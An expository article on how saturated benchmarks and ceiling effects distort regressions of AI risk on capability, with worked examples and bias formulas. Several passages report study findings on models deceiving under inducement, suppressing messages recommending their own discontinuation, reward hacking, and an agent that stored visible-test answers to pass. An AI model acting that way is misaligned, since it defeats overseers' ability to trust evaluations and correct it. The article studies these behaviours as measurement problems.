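# Benchmark Saturation and Ceiling Effects When AI Risk Is Regressed on Capability

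## Risk regressions and the capability axis

A risk regression is a fitted equation that gives the probability or rate of a harmful outcome as a function of an AI model's capability and other variables, such as the setting it works in. The outcome may be a cyberattack that succeeds because the attacker had a model's help, or an action a model takes on its own that its operators would not have allowed. Capability is normally measured by a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the model completes. On most benchmarks, the strongest models score close to the maximum within months or a few years. The scores then no longer distinguish those models from one another, so the regression has the least information about the most capable models, where the stakes are highest.

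The simplest risk regression is a straight line:

log-odds(risk) = a + b × capability

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it happens, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The intercept a is the log-odds for a model of capability zero. Each further unit of capability adds the slope b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b). Other variables enter as extra terms on the right-hand side. An equation of this form is called a logistic regression.

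Fitting the line to log-odds keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line fitted to the probability itself would eventually leave that range. The log-odds scale also measures proportional changes in the odds. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that a rise from 1% to 5% is far more significant than one from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the steps from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10% and from 33% to 50% are all about the same length, because each roughly doubles the odds.

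### Why index risk to capability

Järviniemi and his co-authors, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, fitted logistic regressions to 628,653 test runs of 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. The outcome was unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI, and the predictors were 12 features of the setting, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people around it. When they pooled models, they gave each pairing of model and workplace its own intercept. This suits a study of how settings change behaviour, but the regression can't predict how often a new model will misbehave, because its intercepts are unknown until someone tests it.

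The separate model intercepts can be replaced with a + b × capability. Data from older models are used to estimate a and b, so a new model needs only a capability score to get a risk estimate. This helps most when harm is rare. If a model causes an incident once in 5,000 runs on average, a test of 5,000 runs has more than a one-in-three chance of showing none, and Järviniemi and colleagues saw zero cases in many of their pairings. A count of zero gives little information about a single model's risk, but it still helps estimate a and b when combined with data from other models.

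The other reason for using benchmarks is speed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the kinds of evidence that could be used to estimate risk. Red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and uplift studies (people attempting a task with and without a model's help) are the most thorough, but they are expensive, apply to only one model and go out of date fast. Incident reports are too scarce. The paper therefore uses benchmarks, which are cheap and work across models, but only those on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

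Murray and his co-authors, however, ask experts to map capability to risk instead of fitting a line to data. They consider a direct function from one to the other desirable but not feasible, because the dynamics between the two are too complex. For each of about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty, an expert estimates a quantity such as the chance that a criminal group could build a given piece of malware if that task were the hardest its model could reliably solve. Interpolating between the answers gives a curve. An earlier exercise of this kind, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and proposed the result as a source of indicative probabilities for future models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also treat benchmark scores as proxies for capability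 and map them to parts of an expected-harm calculation, using parameter values they describe as illustrative.

A mapping from benchmark scores to risk cannot extend past the benchmark's top score, whether the mapping comes from data or from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated annual damage in nine attack scenarios at two points, the best AI performance at the time and "saturation", at which AI reliably performs every task in the benchmarks. Estimated risk was significantly higher at saturation. A model that can do much more than those tasks gets the same score as one that only just completes them, so both get the same risk estimate.

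The straight line also relies on the strong assumption that models of equal capability carry equal risk once the other variables are accounted for. This is plausible for misuse, because a model that can do more of an attacker's work gives more help. The evidence is mixed at best for a model's own conduct. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, plotted the deception rates of nine models against their scores on outside benchmarks. On tool-use tasks, stronger models generally deceived less when the set-up gave them a reason to deceive, but on coding tasks they tended, weakly, to deceive more. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol had similar capability scores for long tasks, yet under inducement they deceived in 94% and 48% of those tasks, respectively. Several other models came close to 100% on the same tasks, so the deception rate also had a ceiling effect.

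Other studies find no slope or a negative one. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, report that general capability is largely decoupled from the tendency to choose a harmful tool. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) ran a logistic regression on emails between trading agents, using the capability gap between sender and receiver to predict misaligned messages. The odds ratio was 1.04 (p = 0.91), where 1 means no effect. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that rates of reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting it, generally rose from release to release until they fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so a line fitted to the earlier releases would have predicted the wrong direction. Those rates also depend on how many loopholes each task left open, so they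 describe the tested releases more than any fixed trait of the models.

So an analyst has to estimate b, along with terms for other relevant factors such as the developer or the kind of task. The analyst can only estimate b if the capability axis is sound.

### From capability to score

Nobody observes capability. What researchers have is scores, and they take the scores to reflect an unobserved quantity, latent capability. The measured quantity that stands in for it in a regression (one benchmark's score, or an index built from several) is the capability covariate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the two with an S-shaped curve:

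score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%. Its slope, which is unrelated to b in the risk regression, is how fast scores rise with capability around that point. The slope is steeper when the tasks are about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

On a benchmark of 100 questions with difficulty 2.5 and slope 2, a model of capability 0 is expected to score 0.7% and a model of capability −1 is expected to score 0.1%. Both will usually get nothing right, so the benchmark cannot distinguish them. Ho and his co-authors give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The floor can also be above zero, since guessing at random among four options gives 25%.

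The curve is steep in the middle. A model of capability 2 scores 27% and a model of capability 3 scores 73%. This gap of 46 questions in 100 is too large for luck to plausibly hide.

Near the ceiling the curve flattens again. Capability 5 gives 99.3%, capability 6 gives 99.9%, and everything above that is within a tenth of a point of 100%. Turning the equation round shows what this does to anyone who wants to recover capability from a score:

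capability = difficulty + ln(score/(1 − score))/slope

At a score of 50%, one percentage point corresponds to 0.02 units of capability on this benchmark. At 99% the curve is 25 times flatter, and one point corresponds to about half a unit. Scores vary less by chance near the top, which offsets part of the loss of precision, but the uncertainty about capability is still about five times as large as in the middle. At 100% the formula gives an infinite capability estimate. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, observes that models improve quickly, so their scores stay in the middle range of any given benchmark only briefly.

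A single capability score cannot capture everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that their fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark of image-based geography. The capability scale also has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark difficulty 0 and slope 1. A risk slope of 0.5 per unit can be interpreted only if the scale is known, so later work depends on common scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks.

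### What a score near the top can mean

Four conditions produce similar-looking results at the top of a leaderboard, and they call for different remedies.

Scores are compressed when real differences in capability produce score differences too small to trust. In principle, more questions can still reveal these differences. On the benchmark above, separating capability 5 from capability 6 by two standard errors would take about 900 questions of the same kind, and separating 7 from 8 would take about 49,000. Compression can also occur below the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark "stagnated" when the top models bunch together at a low score and "saturated" when they bunch near the ceiling, and it grades the bunching with a saturation index.

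A censored score gives only a bound on a model's capability. If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, its capability is at least some value, and every higher value fits the result equally well. Repeating the same questions does not narrow that range. Entering "at least 5" into a regression as "5" is a mistake because it treats a bound as an exact value.

Sometimes a benchmark's ceiling is below 100%, usually because some items are faulty. Suppose 4 of the 100 questions have wrong answer keys, so that even a perfect model scores 96%. An analyst who assumes a maximum of 100% will put 96% into the formula and get a capability of 4.1 for every model that reaches this ceiling, however capable it is. These scores are censored, even though they look like ordinary scores below the maximum.

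A high score is only evidence that models have solved a task. Akhtar and colleagues allow that convergence near the ceiling of a valid benchmark may reflect real mastery, but it may also come from a test too coarse to reveal the remaining weaknesses. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, each with a set of tests that the agent could see and a hidden set that combined the same features in realistic use. Every leading agent came close to a full score on the visible tests. Their results on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models (by their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam) did much worse. One agent had produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Conversely, models may have solved a task completely and still score 96% because of errors in the answer key. Even after a task is solved, capability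 keeps rising, and risk may rise with it.

### Eight models and a benchmark that stops at 5

A small invented example makes the consequences easy to calculate. Eight models have true capabilities 1 to 8, and their risk of causing an incident in a given period follows

log-odds(incident) = −9 + 0.5 × capability

Each unit of capability multiplies the odds of an incident by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The probability rises from about 0.02% for the weakest model to about 0.67% for the strongest. The positive slope is assumed so that estimates can be compared with a known true value.

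The only capability measure is the 100-question benchmark described above, with difficulty 2.5, slope 2 and no faulty items. To simplify the arithmetic, the example replaces the gradual flattening of the S-curve with a sharp cutoff at 5. The benchmark measures capability exactly up to that point and cannot measure anything higher.

| True capability | Log-odds of an incident | Probability of an incident | Score on the S-curve | Capability registered |
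|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.5 | 0.020% | 4.7% | 1 |
| 2 | −8.0 | 0.034% | 26.9% | 2 |
| 3 | −7.5 | 0.055% | 73.1% | 3 |
| 4 | −7.0 | 0.091% | 95.3% | 4 |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.150% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 6 | −6.0 | 0.247% | 99.91% | 5 |
| 7 | −5.5 | 0.407% | 99.99% | 5 |
| 8 | −5.0 | 0.669% | above 99.99% | 5 |

Four of the eight models have the same reading, which is correct for only one of them. The strongest model is about four and a half times as likely to cause an incident as the model of capability 5, but the capability covariate has the same value for both. This biases the slope of any regression that treats the readings as true capability.

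## How to tell that a benchmark has saturated

In the invented example, the analyst knows in advance that the benchmark stops measuring capability at 5, but with a real benchmark, the analyst has to work out from the scores whether differences at the top still reflect differences in capability. The easiest check needs only a leaderboard. The most laborious check, in which experts read the questions that the best models get wrong, is also the most likely to overturn the results of the others.

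### Ties among the top models

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a statistical tie among the top models near the ceiling. A tie further down is stagnation, which may be temporary, since a new kind of model (the first reasoning models, for example) can spread the scores out again. The definition does not depend on human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably.

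Their saturation index grades how close the tie is:

index = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores. SE is the standard error of the gap between them, roughly how much the gap would vary by luck if the same models faced a fresh set of similar questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n^0.5]

where n is the number of questions. An exact tie gives an index of 1, and the index drops towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. Akhtar and colleagues label values from 0.01 to 0.3 low, from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and anything above that very high.

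The study's standard error formula is unusual because it divides by the square root of n, the number of questions, while the textbook formula divides by n. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Dividing by n would give the largest ones such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The drawback of using the square root is that a 400-question benchmark counts as if it had 20 questions.

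Suppose the best model scores 96% on those 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 94%. With the default setting, SE is 6.9 percentage points, R is 0.29 and the index is 0.92, which is very high saturation. With the full 400, SE is 1.5 points, R is 1.3 and the index is 0.18, which is low, even though the models and questions are the same.

The paper's sensitivity test shows the same problem across the whole sample. Switching to the full n kept the benchmarks in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. Comparing the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth kept 48.3% in the same band. Most moves were between neighbouring bands, but some were large. For example, the full n would lower the index for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from the published 0.92 to 0.14. The top five models on that benchmark score between 98.2% and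 99.2%.

The word "low" is also misleading. Under a conventional 95% test, two scores are tied if the gap is under 1.96 standard errors, and an R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02. So nearly everything in the "low" band is a tie, including the 400-question case. The index is useful for ranking many benchmarks, but R with the full n is better for judging a single one.

Comparing the best model with the fifth-best can also hide a ceiling. In the eight-model example, the benchmark gives the four strongest models the same reading, but the fifth-best, with capability 4, has an expected score of 95.3%. The index is therefore only moderate, at 0.61, and with the full n it is "very low", at 0.007. Comparing the best model with the third-best gives 0.99. Because a risk regression depends on how many of its models are at the ceiling, it helps to compute the gap between the best model and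 each of the others.

If the results for each question are available, a paired comparison is more informative than either version of the formula. The formula treats the two scores as independent, even though both models answer the same questions. On 400 questions, scores of 96% and 94% mean 16 and 24 wrong answers. If the better model's 16 errors are all among the other's 24, the models differ on eight questions and the better one gets all eight right. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, the models differ on about 38 questions, split roughly 23 to 15, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

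### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and how its questions were written. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included the other properties. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but that trend was not statistically significant on its own.

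Several features expected to protect benchmarks from saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with hidden test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and free-form benchmarks were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also newer. Citation counts had no detectable association with saturation after controlling for age. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

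Two of these findings deserve less weight than the rest. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit from keeping tests private. More questions also reduce the SE, which lowers the index for the same scores, so some of the apparent protection from larger tests comes from how the index is calculated.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark regularly updated to keep its questions out of training data, gets 0.99, the highest of the paper's worked cases, even though its top models score only about 79%. To tell whether LiveBench is saturated or progress on it has merely stalled, we would need to know the highest achievable score.

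### Compression

An analyst can estimate how much difference in capability a tie might conceal by converting the noise in a score into units of capability. The S-shaped curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale, and the standard error of a score's log-odds is approximately 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the score as a fraction. The table applies this formula to a benchmark of 500 questions. The last column converts the result to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by dividing it by 0.21, the slope that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 is at 150.

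| Score | Wrong answers out of 500 | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error, log-odds | Standard error, ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 50 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 98% | 10 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 3.0 |

The uncertainty in ECI points is about seven times as large at a score of 99.5% as at 50%. This estimate includes only the variation from which questions are in the test. Scores also vary with the prompt and the software around the model, so the true uncertainty is larger.

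ARC-AGI's published difficulty is 145.4. A model at ECI 140 should score about 25% on it and a model at ECI 145 about 48%. About 30 questions would be enough to detect that difference at two standard errors. Between ECI 169 and ECI 174, also a five-point gap, the expected score rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Detecting that difference would take around 1,800 questions, and a handful of ambiguous puzzles would obscure it.

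Organisations notice when the benchmarks they run saturate. Vals AI has stopped running new models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Its *GPQA Diamond* page, updated in September 2026, lists the top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place are about one and a half questions apart.

### Item information

The table assumes that all the questions are alike, which they never are. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, and it gives a general version of the same calculation. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use its two-parameter form, in which every question has its own difficulty and slope. The information that one question provides about a model is

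information = slope² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Information is greatest when the model's capability equals the question's difficulty. There p is 50% and the information is slope²/4. It falls away on both sides, because a question that a model is almost sure to get right, or almost sure to get wrong, reveals little about it. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

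For the 100-question benchmark in the running example (difficulty 2.5, slope 2), total information is 100 for a model of capability 2.5, so the standard error is 0.1. At capability 5, total information falls to about 2.7 and the standard error rises to 0.6. The standard error is 1.7 at capability 6 and about 12 at capability 8, which is wider than the range of capabilities across the eight models. The formula's approximation has broken down by then, but it is still true that the benchmark can't locate that model on the capability scale.

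Making a benchmark's questions equally hard reduces the information it gives about models far from that difficulty. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with the same difficulty of 145.4 but a slope of only 0.08. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If every question follows its benchmark's overall curve (a simplification), an ARC-AGI question carries about seven times as much information as a WeirdML question for a model at ECI 145. At ECI 169, the WeirdML question carries more than twice as much as the ARC-AGI question. A risk regression that has to cover several generations of models may therefore do better with a benchmark with a flatter curve, such as WeirdML.

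Hofmann and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, to track which questions are most informative as a model improves. In a simulated training run with 50 checkpoints, these shifted from very easy questions at the start to very hard ones at the end. They propose picking each question according to the model's estimated ability so far, as adaptive exams do for students. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation between training progress and measured ability was 0.76, up from 0.48 for the comparison method. Adaptive selection restores a benchmark's ability to distinguish models only while it still has questions about as hard as the models can manage.

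To check for saturation, one can add up the information each question provides at the estimated capability of the strongest models, and see whether the resulting standard error is small compared with the capability differences that matter for risk. This requires question-level results from many models. It also assumes that a capable enough model answers every question correctly, which isn't true of real benchmarks.

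### Faulty items and the practical ceiling

Faulty items can make up a large share of a benchmark. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, they traced 194 to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model itself. One automatic grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

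Flawed questions and grading errors can make progress on a benchmark look stalled. The clearest example is the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard. Before physicists audited these questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%, while Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 47.0%. After the physicists removed the flawed questions and corrected the grading, the three models scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%, respectively.

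The audit also gives a rough estimate of the practical ceiling. The physicists reviewed the 98 questions, out of 202, that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and found 86 defective and 4 misgraded. That leaves 112 questions, or about 55% of the test, on which a correct answer could earn credit. The leading models were therefore much closer to the top of the test than a score of 47% suggests. Because the audit began with one model's failures, removing the flawed questions probably raises that model's score more than its rivals' scores, which may account for part of the new gap between them.

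OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) applied a similar method to 500 coding tasks taken from real bug reports. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) seriously flawed. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which puts the ceiling near 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%.

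Disagreement about a benchmark's ceiling matters a great deal for the capability covariate, because near the top the estimated ceiling can affect the covariate more than the score does. If the curve levels off at a ceiling below 100%, the log-odds of a score become ln(score/(ceiling − score)). A score of 80.9% corresponds to log-odds of 1.4 with a ceiling of 100%, 1.7 with 95%, 2.2 with 90% and 3.4 with 83.6%. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 83.6% raises the log-odds about as much as raising the score from 50% to 88% on a test without errors.

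A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than 100% minus the share of faulty items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks is 80.3%. One reason is that some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. But they marked 34.1% of tasks as broken in all, so even if models passed every task with undemanding tests, the ceiling would be about 75% if the other broken tasks were impossible. Models must therefore be passing some of the tasks that reviewers considered unfair.

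Contamination can raise a model's score above a benchmark's practical ceiling, because the model may remember information from training that the tasks don't provide. The excess has nothing to do with capability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's reviewers thought almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes.

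### Estimating the ceiling without a full audit

A faster alternative to an expert audit is to estimate the ceiling from the rate at which experts agree on the answers, as a 2024 post on an NYU site suggested. That rate was 74% for GPQA, and the post argued that gains beyond it would not be purely gains in the skill under test. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The comparison is loose, because the Diamond questions are a subset chosen partly for expert agreement. But the agreement rate also tends to put the ceiling too low, because it counts every expert mistake against the benchmark.

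Another shortcut is to pool every problem that any model has ever solved. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and found that the share of problems it had solved at least once was levelling off below 50%. Adding all the other models' runs brought the total to 57%, and Epoch guessed that it would stay below 70% however many more runs were added. The pooled figure is a lower bound on the benchmark's ceiling, provided the credited answers are correct, but it doesn't show whether the unsolved problems are too hard or broken. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

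Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimate a ceiling for each question from the pattern of answers alone. Their four-parameter curve adds a lower limit for guessing and an upper limit d, which is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model will match the answer key:

P(correct) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The average of d over all questions is then the practical ceiling, the score that an arbitrarily strong model should get. But d is hard to estimate for a single question. On one mislabelled question, the fit gave 0.73 from one starting point and a value near zero from another. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flag the question if d = 0 fits the answers better, which happens when stronger models are more likely to disagree with the answer key.

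When this method was tested on about 21,000 questions and 114 models, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. It based its verdicts on the judgments of several strong models, so the figure measures agreement with AI reviewers. The flagged questions can also help detect contamination, since a model that matches wrong answer keys has probably learned them. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

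A low d can also mean that the question is too hard for every model tested so far, and response patterns alone don't always show whether that is the case. The results also depend on which models are tested. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) flagged questions on which stronger models did unexpectedly worse than weaker ones. For the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, it flagged 3.8% of questions with one family of six models and 28.1% with a mixed set of six. The paper treats a flag as a reason to look at the question, not as proof of a fault, so someone still has to read each flagged question before using the ceiling in a regression.

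## What a ceiling does to the estimated risk slope

Suppose the analyst skips these checks and fits the risk regression to the readings as they stand. In the running example, the eight models then enter with capabilities 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. To keep chance out of the calculation, suppose too that the analyst knows each model's log-odds of an incident exactly. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. With the true capabilities it returns the true slope, 0.5. With the capped readings it returns

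log-odds(incident) = −9.43 + 0.71 × reading

The slope is the sum of (reading − mean reading) × (log-odds − mean log-odds) over all models, divided by the sum of (reading − mean reading)². With the true capabilities, the two sums are 21 and 42. With the capped readings, they are 12.5 and 17.5. The cap shrinks the second sum proportionally more than the first, so the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.71. An analyst would conclude that one unit of capability roughly doubles the odds of an incident, when it multiplies them by 1.65.

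The forecast errs in the opposite direction for the strongest models, whose risk it underestimates. Every model at the ceiling has a reading of 5, so the fitted log-odds are −5.86 and the predicted risk is 0.29%. That is nearly twice the true risk of the capability-5 model (0.15%) but less than half that of the capability-8 model (0.67%). A later model of capability 10 would also get a reading of 5 and a forecast of 0.29%, but its true risk would be about 1.8%.

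Both errors come from the four top models, whose risk keeps rising while their reading stays at 5. Least squares tilts the line upwards to pass near the middle of that vertical stack of points, which makes the slope too steep. Because no reading exceeds 5, the line's highest prediction is roughly the middle of the stack.

The steep slope also causes errors when capability is later measured better. If a harder test shows that the new model's capability is 10 and the analyst puts 10 into the old equation, the forecast jumps to 9.2%, about five times too high. The same fit can therefore understate or overstate the model's risk, depending on which capability figure the analyst uses.

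The usual summary of the fit shows no sign of a problem. The line accounts for 85% of the variation in log-odds, which most analysts would consider good for eight data points.

Real studies count incidents and fit a logistic regression to the counts. If each of the eight models had the same very large number of runs, the slope would be about 0.89 and the forecast at the ceiling about 0.36%. The logistic fit has a larger error in the slope because it gives more weight to models with more incidents, which are the ones at the ceiling.

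The error also grows with each release. The table shows the least-squares line refitted as models are added in order of capability.

| Models in the fit | Fitted slope | Predicted risk at the ceiling | True risk of the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (capability 1 to 5) | 0.50 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 6 (1 to 6) | 0.56 | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| 8 (1 to 8) | 0.71 | 0.29% | 0.67% |
| 10 (1 to 10) | 0.88 | 0.46% | 1.80% |

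Someone who updated this regression at every release would see the slope rise and might report that risk is becoming more sensitive to capability. The estimate for the model of capability 5 would triple even though the model had not changed.

### Why the slope is always too steep

Economists met this problem in surveys that record high incomes only as "$100,000 and above". Analysts then use the capped figure to explain something else, such as spending. Rigobon and Stoker (2003), in *Censored Regressors and Expansion Bias*, proved that in a regression with one explanatory variable the slope then comes out too large in absolute value. For a cap at the top, their result can be written as

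relative bias = (cap − mean reading) × (mean hidden amount) / (variance of the readings)

The hidden amount is how far a model's true capability exceeds the cap. In the running example it is 1, 2 and 3 for the three strongest models and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.75. The cap minus the mean reading is 1.25, and the variance of the readings is 2.19. The relative bias is therefore 0.75 × 1.25 / 2.19 = 0.43, and the estimated slope is 0.5 × 1.43 = 0.71 instead of the true 0.5.

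Both factors in the numerator are positive whenever some models lie above the cap and others below it, so collecting more models does not remove the bias. The bias exaggerates negative slopes as well as positive ones. Some of the studies of model conduct described earlier found that more capable models misbehave less, and a ceiling would make capability look more protective than it is.

Rigobon and Stoker simulated the effect for a variable with a bell-shaped distribution. The slope was 14.5% too steep when 20% of the observations were above the cap, 32.2% too steep with 40%, and 65.9% too steep with 60%. For the same total share of capped observations, the bias is larger when they are split between a floor and a ceiling than when they are all at the ceiling. A data set that runs from early models scoring zero to current models scoring 100% has both.

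Their result depends on every model facing the same cap. Stoker and Rigobon (2009), in *Bias From Censored Regressors*, found that least squares makes slopes too flat when the cut-off varies independently of the true value. That could happen if evaluators stopped testing each model when its budget ran out, and the budgets were unrelated to capability. Random error in scores also flattens slopes, so a regression with noisy scores and a ceiling can come close to the right slope by luck.

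Matsouaka and Atem (2020), in *Regression with a right-censored predictor, using inverse probability weighting methods*, warn that replacing capped values with a constant treats a guess as a measurement and can make confidence intervals too narrow.

### A threshold that isn't there

When the risk of the eight models is plotted against the capped reading, it climbs steadily up to a reading of 4. The plot is vertical at a reading of 5, where risk ranges from 0.15% to 0.67%. The change looks more dramatic against the raw benchmark score. Risk rises from 0.02% to 0.09% as the score goes from 5% to 95%, then more than sevenfold within the last five points. The true relation is a straight line on the log-odds scale with no break, though either plot could easily be misread as evidence that dangerous behaviour emerges suddenly once models master the benchmark.

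A formal test can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the analyst adds a variable that equals 1 for models at the ceiling and 0 for the others, to see whether risk jumps there. The line through the four weaker models predicts log-odds of −6.5 at a reading of 5, but the four models at the ceiling average −5.75. The estimated jump is 0.75, which slightly more than doubles the odds. It equals the four models' average hidden capability, 1.5 units, multiplied by the true slope of 0.5. After models of capability 9 and 10 arrive, the estimated jump grows to 1.25, which multiplies the odds by 3.5.

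Analysts also add such a variable for the opposite reason, to try to correct for the cap. Rigobon and Stoker (2007) showed in *Estimation with Censored Regressors* that this common practice neither corrects the bias nor improves the estimates. In the running example, the variable does return the slope among the weaker models to 0.5, but only as dropping the four models at the ceiling would. The forecast is still poor because it gives every model at the ceiling the same 0.32%. If the regression includes other variables related to capability, they can still pick up the effect of capability differences hidden by the cap.

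A cluster of models at the benchmark's ceiling can't be evidence of a risk threshold, because a steady rise in risk would produce the same cluster. A threshold could still exist, for example if a model becomes useful to attackers only when it can complete every step of an attack.

### How the error reaches other variables

Risk regressions usually include variables besides capability. An analyst may want to know whether a training method makes models safer, or whether newer models are riskier than older ones of equal capability. If such a variable is correlated with the capability differences among models at the ceiling, its coefficient will include some of the effect of capability on risk that the benchmark score no longer captures.

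Suppose that the developers of the two strongest models, with capabilities 7 and 8, used a new training method that has no effect on risk. A least-squares regression on the capped reading and use of the method gives the method a coefficient of 1.06, which falsely implies that it nearly triples the odds of an incident. The estimated capability slope improves to 0.56, close to the true value.

The error can even reverse the sign of a real effect. If the new method actually lowers the log-odds by 0.5, which cuts the odds by 39%, the same regression gives it a coefficient of +0.56, so the method appears to raise the odds by about 75%.

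Release date is a more extreme case. If the eight models came out one per quarter in order of capability, date tracks capability perfectly. The regression gives the benchmark a coefficient of zero and the date a coefficient of 0.5 per quarter, so the analyst would conclude that capability is irrelevant. The forecasts stay accurate as long as each new model is one unit more capable than the last. But a small, weak model released next year would get the same forecast as a frontier model released at the same time.

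Two statistical papers on health data describe this pattern. *Estimating linear regression models in the presence of a censored independent variable* (2004) simulated a capped variable alongside an uncapped one. The capped variable's coefficient was substantially biased, and the other's was slightly biased. When the two variables were highly correlated, the capped variable's estimate improved while the other's got worse, as happened with the training method above. Rigobon and Stoker's simulations show the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.9 between the variables and 40% of observations above the cap, the capped variable's coefficient was 21.4% too small instead of too large, because the second variable had become the better predictor of the values hidden by the cap.

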